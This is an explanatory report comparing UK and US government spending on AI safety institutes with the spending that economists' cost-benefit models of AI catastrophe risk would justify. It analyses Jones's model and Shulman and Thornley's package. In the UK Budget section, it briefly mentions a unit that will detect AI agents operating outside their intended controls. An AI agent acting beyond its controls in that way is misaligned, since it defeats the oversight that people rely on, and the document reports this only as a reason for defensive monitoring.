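# Government AI safety budgets compared with the spending that cost-benefit analysis would justify

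## Statistical lives, spending ceilings and public budgets

Several governments now pay public bodies to test advanced AI systems and study how they might cause disasters. Economists have begun to estimate how much governments should spend, using cost-benefit analysis, which weighs the cost of a policy against the money value of its effects. Their estimates far exceed actual budgets. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) modelled how much the United States could justify spending to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. In most of his scenarios, the justified amount was at least 1% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year, even counting only people alive today. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, put 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal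 office that tests new AI models, gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Jones's percentage covers everything a society might spend on the problem, public or private, while the $10 million pays for one office. The two figures are therefore not quite comparable, but the gap between them is still large enough to need explaining. The larger figure is based on the price that ordinary people put on a small risk.

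### The price of a small risk

If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death among them. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total that people would pay to prevent one expected death when many of them each carry a small part of the risk. The life is "statistical" because nobody can say whose it is. The VSL does not measure what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

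Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways economists find out what people would pay. Economists can ask them, which yields stated preferences, or observe what they buy and which jobs they take, which yields revealed preferences. European agencies tend to rely on stated preferences, while US agencies rely mainly on wage data.

Some jobs, such as servicing nuclear reactors or flying new planes, carry an unusual risk of death, and employers must pay extra to fill them. If a job adds 1 in 10,000 to a worker's yearly risk of death and pays $1,000 a year more than a similar safe job, the workers who take it are accepting $10 million per expected death. But dangerous jobs also differ from safe ones in skill, hours and discomfort, so it is hard for researchers to isolate the pay for danger.

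Purchases of bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags provide the same kind of evidence, but each gives only a bound. Someone who spends $20 on an alarm that lowers their chance of dying by 1 in 500,000 values a statistical life at $10 million or more, while someone who knows the odds and doesn't buy it values one at less. Researchers need data on many buyers and many prices to find the value between these bounds.

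To justify a safety rule, a US agency multiplies the number of deaths it expects the rule to prevent by the VSL and compares the result with the rule's cost. At $10 million a life, a rule that prevents 50 deaths a year is worth up to $500 million a year. Future deaths count for less because agencies discount later benefits at a fixed yearly rate. Shulman and Thornley give rates of 2% and 3% for the Environmental Protection Agency, and 3% and 7% for the White House office that reviews regulations. The choice of rate matters for a danger that may be a decade away, since preventing a death ten years from now is worth about $7.4 million today at 3% and about $5.1 million at 7%.

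The value of a statistical life is open to dispute. Jones uses $10 million, while the Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

### From one person to a whole country

Jones applies the same multiplication to AI, using a 1% chance of extinction over the next two decades as a benchmark. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person, which is more than the United States' GDP per person of around $85,000. For about 342 million Americans the total is $34 trillion, more than the roughly $31 trillion the whole economy produces in a year.

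The $100,000 is somewhat less odd given that it buys protection for the rest of a life, perhaps 40 years or more, whereas GDP is a yearly flow. People could pay over many years. The more serious problem is that simple multiplication doesn't work at this scale. Economists measure the VSL on risks of around 1 in 10,000, and the AI calculation applies it to a risk a hundred times as large. The amount people will pay per unit of risk falls as the risk grows, because each additional dollar is harder to give up and nobody can pay more than they have.

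Jones builds this into his model by assuming that the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of consumption, so that a person who must live on half as much feels the loss of each dollar four times as keenly. On that assumption the correction takes a simple form. Let *W* be the sum that simple multiplication gives, and *c* what the person would otherwise consume over the period in which they pay. Leaving aside interest and borrowing, the most they would pay is

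*W* × *c* / (*W* + *c*)

Consumption per person in the United States was about $56,000 in 2023. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, *W* is $1,000 and the formula gives $982, so the shortcut introduces little error. For a risk of 1%, *W* is $100,000, and the formula gives about $36,000 if the whole payment has to come out of a single year, or about $85,000 if people can spread it over ten years. The result stays below *c* however large *W* is.

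When everyone in a country faces the same large bill at once, the country has far less room to borrow than a single worker would, so the payment period matters a great deal. Over ten years, the corrected total for the United States is about $29 trillion, or $2.9 trillion a year, which is about 9% of GDP. That is near the top of the 5% to 10% of income that Jones suggests for a risk that arrives within 10 to 20 years. The correction lowers the spending ceiling, but the ceiling is still far above present budgets.

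### Ceilings and optimal spending

All of these sums are what people would pay to eliminate the risk completely. A government can only reduce the risk somewhat, at some cost, so the amount worth spending may be very much smaller.

A hypothetical example shows how much smaller. A town of 100,000 people lies below a dam, and there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the dam will burst and kill them all. At $10 million a life, eliminating the risk is worth $1,000 per person, or $100 million to the town. That is the spending ceiling, the most the town could pay before costs exceed benefits. The engineers can remove only half of the risk, so the ceiling for their work is $50 million. They propose three jobs.

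| Job | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Value to the town | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the gates | $5 million | 20% | $20 million | +$15 million |
| Thicken the wall | $10 million | 15% | $15 million | +$5 million |
| Rebuild the foundations | $30 million | 15% | $15 million | −$15 million |

The whole programme costs $45 million and is worth $50 million, so it passes a cost-benefit test, but it is still a mistake because the new foundations cost twice what they are worth. The town does best to repair the gates, thicken the wall and stop at $15 million, which is its optimal spending. Where a budget can rise dollar by dollar, optimal spending is the amount at which the last dollar buys exactly one dollar of benefit.

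Now suppose the gates cost $25 million and the wall $20 million. No job is worth its price any longer, so optimal spending falls to zero. It falls because effectiveness, meaning how much of the risk a given amount of spending removes, has fallen. The dam is as dangerous as before, the townspeople value their lives as highly, and both ceilings are unchanged.

How much spending would reduce AI risk is largely a guess. In his simulations, Jones assumes that spending a full year of the country's GDP would eliminate anywhere from none to 99% of the removable risk. Gilson reports that the right amount to spend was zero in about a third of those simulations.

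The published figures therefore need to be separated into spending ceilings and estimates of optimal spending before they are compared with a budget. The $100,000 per person is a ceiling for removing the whole risk. After allowing for discounting and for people being ten years older, Jones puts that ceiling at 120% of one year's GDP, or 60% if money can remove only half of the risk. His 1% of GDP a year is an estimate of optimal spending. It is also a yearly rate, while the ceilings are totals. Ten years at 1% add up to 10% of one year's GDP. When both are measured in the same units, optimal spending can never exceed the ceiling for the risk reduction it buys, because a government can always choose to spend nothing.

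### The institutes and the two ways of counting

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025, is a directorate of the country's science ministry. It studies what advanced AI can do and how it affects society, and it develops and tests ways to reduce the risks. It tests the most powerful models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its staff recently compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of the leading closed models, and found that the best open models were four to seven months behind.

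CAISI, its American counterpart, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists its work under the new name: voluntary agreements with AI developers, unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, assessments of foreign AI systems, and help with voluntary standards. By October 2026 it had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the budget papers for fiscal 2026 and 2027 use CAISI. In November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

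How much a government spends on AI safety depends on what is counted. A narrow count includes only the bodies and grants devoted to the safety of advanced AI. A broad count adds work on AI standards, and the cyber defence and biosecurity programmes that AI has prompted. In a letter to congressional appropriators, House members (2026) noted that Congress had given NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for CAISI. Only the $10 million belongs in the narrow count, while the broad count includes all $55 million. In Britain, the broad count also includes the programmes reported in Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*: the biosecurity laboratory, a National Cyber Shield and a centre that will look for software vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure.

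Neither count measures AI safety spending exactly. A laboratory that detects dangerous pathogens protects people whether or not anyone used AI to design them, so the broad count includes money that also serves other purposes. But leaving the laboratory out omits a real defence against one way AI might kill large numbers of people. Even the narrow count includes some work other than safety, because CAISI's duties include tracking international competition in AI and opposing foreign rules that the Commerce Department considers burdensome to American technology.

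## How much spending the calculations justify

Whether a $10 million budget is small depends on what the spending would be worth. Three calculations estimate this in dollars for the United States. Shulman and Thornley price a package of specific measures, Jones solves for the best share of national income to spend, and an online post combines probabilities from a forecasting tournament with Shulman and Thornley's method. The results range from $300 million a year to nearly $5 trillion, largely because the calculations measure different things.

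### A ten-year package of measures

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. To estimate how likely one is, they rely mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next hundred years at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. Ord reached the 10% by combining a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 with a 20% chance of disaster if it does.

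The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of catastrophe within the century. Spread evenly, that is about 1.85% per decade. Since the world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in an event that kills 5 billion. Each American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe is therefore about 1% over the decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

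Spreading the risk evenly over time is doubtful for AI, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the worst danger may be more than ten years off. This matters less than it might, because the benefit calculation uses the amount by which the package lowers the risk, not the 1.85% total. They assume a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of that total.

To guard against pandemics, they would fund better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most dangerous virus families, safer laboratories and a Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. To reduce the risk of nuclear war, they favour taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert and keeping AI out of nuclear command systems, among other steps. For AI, they propose research on alignment (making powerful systems do what people intend), interpretability (understanding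 how neural networks work inside) and governance. The costs of these measures over ten years are as follows.

| Measures | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Federal pandemic plan ($88.2 billion for five years, doubled) | $176.4 billion |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory ($18.4 billion to build, $10.4 billion a year to run) | $122.4 billion |
| Larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
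| Nuclear measures | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion. They then work out the benefit in four steps:

- A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by 5/9 of that, or about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, this prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
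- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the $1.27 trillion becomes $646 billion.

The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test, with $646 billion of benefits against $400 billion of costs. Shulman and Thornley used the lowest value of life and the highest discount rate in official use, and they assumed that the government pays everything at the start while the benefit arrives only at the end. With the figures they find more reasonable (a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. Multiplying the VSL by the change in risk also causes few problems here, because a change of 0.055 percentage points, or 5.5 in 10,000, is fairly close to the small risks on which economists measure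 the VSL.

The assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk has much less support. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that match ours as far as anyone can tell, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They call this a low bar and say that a full defence would take more space than they have. A somewhat smaller reduction would still justify the package, because its break-even risk reduction, the smallest fall in the probability of catastrophe that would justify its cost, is about 0.06 points.

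The margin is smaller if the benefit is valued in quality-adjusted life years (years of life in good health), as health economists often do for treatments. At $100,000 per quality-adjusted life year, Shulman and Thornley put the benefit at about $412 billion, barely above the cost. At the older American threshold of $50,000, the benefit would be about $206 billion and the package as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test, although they believe many of the separate measures would still pass. They argue that the older threshold has no principled basis and that nobody has updated it for inflation since the mid-1990s.

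### How little of the package concerns AI

AI accounts for more than half of the risk in this calculation and about 3% of the cost. Almost 94% of the money goes to biological threats, and Shulman and Thornley have an independent argument for that part. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. A government could accept this argument without believing any forecast about an event that has never happened.

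The AI measures have no such support, and Shulman and Thornley do not say how much of the 0.1 percentage points comes from them. But on the same inputs, $10 billion of AI research breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Ord's figures imply an AI risk of about 1% for the decade, so the research would have to remove only about 1/700 of that risk.

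Shulman and Thornley's analysis gives good support for spending $1 billion a year on AI safety, but it doesn't support spending hundreds of billions, because they never set out costs for an AI programme of that size. Their $646 billion figure is the most that would be worth spending to reduce three risks combined, and most of the measures they would fund with it are unrelated to AI.

### Why only people now alive

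Shulman and Thornley wrote the chapter partly to correct longtermism, the view that we should give very heavy weight to future generations in present decisions. One longtermist argument is that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because so many good lives would never begin. Many people reject that premise, and acting on the argument would require too much. For tiny reductions in risk, a government might have to pay scientists large salaries to abandon risky fields, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and voters would not keep it in office.

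Cost-benefit analysis avoids the problem because it rests on what present citizens would pay for their own safety. The $646 billion figure is slightly broader, since it covers everyone living in the United States at the end of the decade. Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025. The benefit to those Americans is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

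Neither figure counts the lives of people outside the United States. If other countries shared the cost, a larger programme could pass a cost-benefit test. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious figures, but worth the cost for a group of countries.

### The comparison with Covid

Jones begins with Covid, which killed 1.3 million Americans, a mortality rate Jones puts at about 0.3%. In response, people cut back on work, travel and shopping, and the country gave up nearly 4% of GDP. Many AI experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large, so Jones suggests that a similar effort to reduce it could be worthwhile.

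Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody showed that 4% of GDP was the right amount to spend. In an earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44%. That figure is an upper limit because it assumes the spending would prevent every death.

The 4% is harder to interpret because the 0.3% is the death toll that remained after people had taken precautions, so it doesn't show how large the danger was beforehand or how much the lost income reduced it. People who stayed at home also knew they were protecting themselves immediately, while funding AI research offers no such assurance. The Covid episode is decent evidence that Americans will accept a large loss of income when they see a deadly threat, but it doesn't show what a dollar of AI safety spending would achieve.

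### Jones's model

Jones has circulated several drafts, and the results below come from version 0.5, dated 17 March 2025. Its numbers match those in his January draft, but its wording is milder. The January draft called spending at least 1% of GDP "optimal" in most scenarios, while version 0.5 says it "can be justified". The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), keeps the milder wording in its abstract, and Jones's August 2025 slides give the same simulation results.

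The only decision in the model is how an average American divides their income between consumption and safety during a dangerous period, which lasts ten years in the baseline. At the end of the period, either AI kills everyone or people live out the rest of their lives. Jones assumes that society will develop AI in any case, so the model doesn't include the option of stopping.

The risk of extinction depends on how much people have spent. Jones writes the relationship with an exponential, but it comes to this:

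risk = *δ* × [(1 − *φ*) + *φ* × (1 − *ξ*)^*k*]

Here *δ* is the risk if nobody spends anything, and *φ* is the share of that risk that spending could remove. The effectiveness term *ξ* is the fraction of the removable part that one year's GDP would eliminate, and *k* is the amount spent, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, *δ* is 1% and both *φ* and *ξ* are one half. Spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending brings it below 0.5%.

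The second ingredient is a utility function, which measures how much a given level of consumption *c* is worth to the person. In the baseline it is

*u*(*c*) = *ū* − 1/*c*

The constant *ū* stands for the value of being alive at all. The term 1/*c* reflects the falling value of extra dollars, as does the correction for large risks. Jones sets the value of staying alive using the $10 million VSL, which equals about 180 years of average consumption. Ageing and a discount rate of about 1% a year reduce this to about 120 years by the time the danger arrives.

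The best level of spending satisfies

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *βV*

The left side is the satisfaction a person loses by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the reduction in the chance of extinction that the dollar buys, −*δ*′(*x*), multiplied by the discounted value of the rest of the person's life, *βV*. People should spend more as long as the right side is larger. If it is smaller even for the first dollar, they should spend nothing.

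Putting Jones's baseline numbers into this condition shows how the answer comes about.

| Share of GDP spent each year for ten years | Extinction risk that remains | Benefit of the last dollar in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | $4.20 |
| 5% | 0.85% | $2.70 |
| 10% | 0.75% | $1.70 |
| 15.8% | 0.67% | $1.00 |
| 20% | 0.63% | $0.70 |

The benefit of each additional dollar falls as spending rises, because earlier spending has already removed the risk that was easier to remove and because people have less left to live on. It reaches one dollar when spending is 15.8% of GDP, Jones's baseline result. With GDP at about $31 trillion, that would be $4.9 trillion a year.

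Jones then changes the assumptions one at a time. Halving either the initial risk, to 0.5%, or the VSL lowers the best budget to 8.3%, because the condition depends only on the product of the two. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best budget is 5.9%. More effective spending can also lower the best budget. If a year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk instead of half, the budget drops from 15.8% to 12.5%, because it takes less money to remove most of that risk.

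### The simulations and future generations

Nobody knows the right values for these inputs, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn uniformly at random from a range for each. The initial risk varied from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, and the fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates from 0 to 99%. The value of life ran from $5 million to $15 million and the dangerous period from 5 to 20 years. Jones chose these ranges to reflect ignorance about the inputs and did not estimate them from data.

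Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year across the model's runs, or about $2.5 trillion. The best amount was zero in 33.1% of runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, which leaves fewer than 2% in between. Because the best amount is nearly always either nothing or enormous, the average describes few of the individual runs. The paper's conclusion gives "more than 8%" as the result under the baseline assumptions, but that figure matches the average across runs, and the baseline result is 15.8%.

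All these figures count only people now alive. To include their descendants, Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population. He values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40 and has lived half a lifetime. In the baseline, this triples what extinction would destroy and raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. The simulation average rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the share of runs in which the best level is zero falls to 15%. Raising the upper limit on the risk from 2% to 10%, while counting only people now alive, has a similar effect, with an average of 20.7%.

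Allowing for one extra generation is modest. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) calculates the benefit of halving all human-caused catastrophic risks. Its main case weights a year of life equally whenever it occurs, over about two million years. On that basis, almost any effective measure is worth its price, which is the consequence Shulman and Thornley wanted to avoid.

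### A mismatch in Jones's units

Jones's baseline result, spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, is inconsistent with his own valuation of a life at $10 million. Spending one year's GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk of extinction by 0.25 percentage points. Among 342 million Americans, that prevents 855,000 expected deaths at a cost of $36 million each, which his valuation doesn't justify. The baseline spending is even higher, totaling 1.58 years of GDP, while Jones's own ceiling for removing all of the removable risk is 60% of one year's GDP.

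The problem seems to be a mismatch of units. In the condition for the best level of spending, Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but he measures spending as a share of income over the whole ten-year period. Someone who gives up 1% of their income for ten years loses a tenth of a year's consumption, but the condition counts that loss as a hundredth of a year. It therefore includes the full benefits but only a tenth of the costs.

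Counting all ten years of cost divides every benefit in the table above by ten. The first dollar then buys 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best level of spending in the baseline is zero. Most of Jones's variations also give zero. The exception is the one that includes a future generation, where the best level falls from 29.5% of GDP to about 2.7%. The simulations use the same condition with periods of 5 to 20 years, so their average of 8.1% is also too high, and spending nothing would be best in more than a third of the runs.

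After the correction, the case for large spending depends on a higher risk. Jones's model uses only the product of risk and the value of life, so his published baseline answers still hold for risks ten times as large. Spending 8.3% of GDP a year is right if the initial risk is 5%, and 15.8% is right if it is 10%. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His conclusion still holds at those estimates, but not at his deliberately cautious 1%, unless spending reduces the risk more effectively than he assumes.

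The result also depends on the shape of the risk curve. In Jones's formula the first billion dollars is hardly more effective than the hundredth, so the model leaves out the possibility that a few inexpensive measures would remove some of the risk. If such measures exist, a government should buy them even where a programme costing trillions would be a waste. Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic about a limited budget. They expect $400 billion to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, whereas the same sum on Jones's baseline curve would cut it by less than 0.005 points. Their figure covers three dangers and his covers one, but that is unlikely to explain all of a more than twentyfold difference.

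Jones also offers two rougher estimates that rely less on the curve. One multiplies the effectiveness of spending, the size of the risk and the value of life. In the March draft, he supposes that spending 1% more would lower a 1% risk by at least one ten-thousandth of its size, which gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of GDP. His July 2025 slides give the same 1.8% with a risk a tenth as large and spending ten times as effective, so the inputs are clearly placeholders. Spread over ten years, with the full cost counted, the estimate is 0.18% of GDP, or about $56 billion a year.

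The other estimate comes from the August slides, in which Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion a year. Ten years of this would cost about $1 trillion, or 3.3% of one year's GDP. Jones values removing one percentage point of extinction risk at 120% of one year's GDP, so the programme would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.03 points. On his baseline curve, $1 trillion would lower the risk by only about 0.011 points, so the spending would have to be about 2.4 times as effective as he assumes there to break even.

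### Two neighbouring models

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model the same danger separately from Jones. In their model, a benevolent planner weighs very fast growth after an AI takeover against the chance that the takeover ends in extinction. The planner would pay large sums to avoid even a small chance of extinction, and might prefer not to develop such AI if the risk can't be reduced to zero. The result reverses only if extra consumption can raise people's welfare without limit, and even then the planner would pay a good deal for safety. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world underinvests in AI safety. However, their planner's willingness to pay is an upper limit, and Jones's model also produces a high upper limit, however his units are interpreted.

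Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies how an AI company should divide its computing power between building stronger models, safety research and serving paying customers. In the main scenario, customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the period of rapid AI progress. The extra safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is smaller. Gan presents these figures as results of a conditional scenario, not estimates of the real risk. They still show how much the results of such calculations depend on the assumed effectiveness of safety work. In Gan's scenario, the extra research removes 32% to 44% of the risk by reducing services to one company's customers, while in Jones's baseline, spending a full year of American GDP removes a quarter.

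### Probabilities from a forecasting tournament

The smallest of the three figures comes from an online post, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* In the XPT, or Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, more than 200 people spent four months in 2022 forecasting disasters. The post replaces Ord's probabilities with those of the tournament's superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. They gave a 0.73% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year span by 2050.

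The post treats each such disaster as killing exactly 10% of people. That gives 7.1 million expected deaths worldwide, just under 0.3 million of them American. Reducing the risk by a hundredth, from 0.73% to about 0.723%, would save about 2,750 American lives. At $7 million each, those lives are worth about $19 billion, or $8.4 billion after discounting at 3% a year for 28 years. Dividing that by 28 gives $299 million a year.

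This is the most that would be worth spending to cut the risk by just 1%. Removing the whole risk would be worth 100 times as much, about $30 billion a year. Either figure would be almost seven times as large using the probabilities given by the tournament's AI specialists and other domain experts. The calculation also assumes a 10% death toll, the lowest that fits the question, which lowers the estimated value of reducing the risk. In the post's estimates for 2100, a 1% cut in AI extinction risk is worth $10.5 billion and a 1% cut in AI catastrophe risk only $5.9 billion, even though every extinction is also a catastrophe.

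The writer describes the post as a personal view and says they have not checked the workings, although the steps above reproduce its main figure. The post shows that even forecasts far below Ord's would justify spending up to hundreds of millions of dollars a year to remove 1% of the AI risk. It does not estimate what removing that 1% would cost.

### The three results together

Shulman and Thornley's benefit of $646 billion comes to about $65 billion a year over ten years, more than 200 times the post's $299 million. Three differences account for nearly all of the gap. Shulman and Thornley assume a cut in risk about 14 times as large. They value each percentage point of risk reduction five to six times as highly, mainly because the catastrophes they consider kill more than half of humanity instead of a tenth. They also spread the value over 10 years instead of 28.

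The table gives Jones's results as published and, separately, with all ten years of spending counted as a cost.

| Calculation | Whose lives count | Which risk | Ceiling or optimum | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley | Americans living at the end of the decade | AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together, cut by 0.1 points | Ceiling | $65 billion ($52 billion for people alive in 2025) |
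| Jones, as published | Americans alive now | Extinction from AI, initial risk of 1% (0 to 2% in the simulations) | Optimum | $4.9 trillion in the baseline, $2.5 trillion on average in the simulations |
| Jones, with the full cost counted | Americans alive now | Extinction from AI | Optimum | Zero at an initial risk of 1%, about $2.6 trillion at 5% |
| Tournament post | Americans living in 2050 | AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, cut by 1% of itself | Ceiling | $0.3 billion |

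## What governments spend on AI safety

No government publishes a single figure for its spending on AI safety. Britain and the United States come closest, because each funds a testing institute and lists the amount separately in its public accounts. The other figures can't be added together as they stand, because some cover one year and others five, some are proposals that no legislature has approved, and some are budgets for much larger programmes in which AI safety is a small part.

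### Britain's plan before the October Budget

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funds AISI. In its October 2025 research plans, DSIT (2025) allotted AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. That is a 9% cut, and inflation will further reduce what the money can buy. DSIT said the funding was meant to "maintain current operations", so it had not planned for AISI to grow, even though the systems AISI tests were improving fast.

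Funding of £60 million a year comes to £240 million over the four years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported this same £240 million in June 2025 as AISI's share of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for developing and using AI.

AISI gets about 0.4% of the £55.4 billion in research funding that DSIT itemised for those years. The National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards, gets £558 million over the same period, and the Met Office, the national weather service, gets nearly £1.5 billion. The 2025 review also included up to £500 million, about twice AISI's allotment, for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British AI companies.

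DSIT described all these figures as a guide. It can carry money from one year into the next, take it back from programmes that underspend and put more into those that do well, so AISI may spend more or less than £60 million in any year.

### The Budget of 28 October 2026

John Healey, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced most of the new AI money four days before his first Budget. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), AISI will receive an additional £120 million for testing new systems, research and technical standards. The Straits Times reported that two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

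The £120 million is half the size of AISI's four-year plan, but its effect on the yearly budget depends on how many years it covers. HM Treasury did not state a period for it, though it did for some other items, such as £23 million over three years for an institute that studies the economics of AI. If the £120 million covers the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, AISI's budget rises from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it covers only two years, the budget rises to £120 million a year and then falls back. The government may also revise the later years, since HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) refers to a future spending review.

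AISI's extra money is only a quarter of what the Budget provides for AI security. In *Budget 2026*, a report for the newspaper City AM, Koopman (2026) lists two items missing from the announcement of 24 October: £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit and £24 million for cyber security in public services. These bring the new money to £479 million.

| Item in the 2026 Budget | New money | Count |
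|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Narrow |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Narrow |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Broad only |
| Surveillance of diseases and medical countermeasures | £65 million | Broad only |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Broad only |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million | Broad only |
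| Cyber security in hospitals, schools and local authorities | £24 million | Broad only |
| Total | £479 million | £160 million narrow, £319 million broad only |

The National Agentic Security Unit belongs in the narrow count because it deals with the behaviour of advanced AI itself. It will look for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision) operating outside their intended controls, and respond to the incidents they cause. On 12 October, Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence, were already working out how to respond to such incidents, which could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments normally prepare for. A stricter definition of safety spending might exclude the unit, since much of its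 work will begin only after a system has gone wrong.

The narrow count excludes the £165 million for biosecurity because that money also protects people against natural diseases, as do the pandemic defences that make up most of Shulman and Thornley's package.

The cyber defence money also serves wider purposes. The National Cyber Shield will use AI agents to protect British networks, and £25 million of its £60 million is a challenge fund for companies. Hospitals and schools need this protection against ordinary criminals too, so counting all £154 million for cyber defence as AI safety spending would include much work that the government had reason to fund anyway.

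OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits, which let its scientists use the companies' models for free. That is twice what the government is putting in, but neither count should include the credits, because taxpayers don't fund them and they probably cost the companies less than the stated value.

Published totals for the Budget differ because they cover different items. *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK, gives more than £415 million for AI security, which is the sum of the items in the table excluding the agent unit and the £24 million for public services. Koopman's figure of more than £700 million covers the whole AI package, including investment in British companies, training in chip design and help for local authorities that want to adopt AI.

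A little of that wider money may pay for safety work. techUK puts a scheme for buying research from British companies at £80 million, up from the £60 million HM Treasury had announced four days before the Budget. The scheme covers health and social care as well as AI security and AI assurance (independent checks that a system works as its developer claims). HM Treasury gave no breakdown, so the share for safety is unknown. The government has also promised support for AI verification, which checks claims about how developers built and tested their systems, but the Cabinet Office gave no figure and said details would follow in the coming months.

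### What Congress has given CAISI

American figures need more care because they come from different stages of the budget process. The administration sends Congress a request for each fiscal year, which runs from October to September. Congress can pass an authorization, which permits spending on a purpose and often names an amount, but only an appropriation provides the money. The agency then commits the money by hiring staff and signing contracts, and budget documents call these commitments obligations.

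CAISI's latest full-year appropriation comes from the fiscal 2026 spending bill, which Congress passed in January 2026. The instructions accompanying the bill, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, required NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and set aside "up to" $10 million of its AI money for CAISI. Treating the $55 million as CAISI's budget would overstate it more than fivefold.

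The other $45 million pays for work such as benchmarks, guidelines and technical standards for AI in general. Some of this work makes AI safer in everyday use. For example, NIST's framework for managing AI risk helps organisations find and control problems in the systems they use. But a standard for measuring the accuracy of industrial software has little to do with preventing a catastrophe. NIST doesn't divide the money by the type of risk it addresses, so all $45 million goes into the broad count only.

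CAISI's $10 million budget for fiscal 2026 is the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Adjusted for inflation, the centre's budget has fallen since it was the AI Safety Institute.

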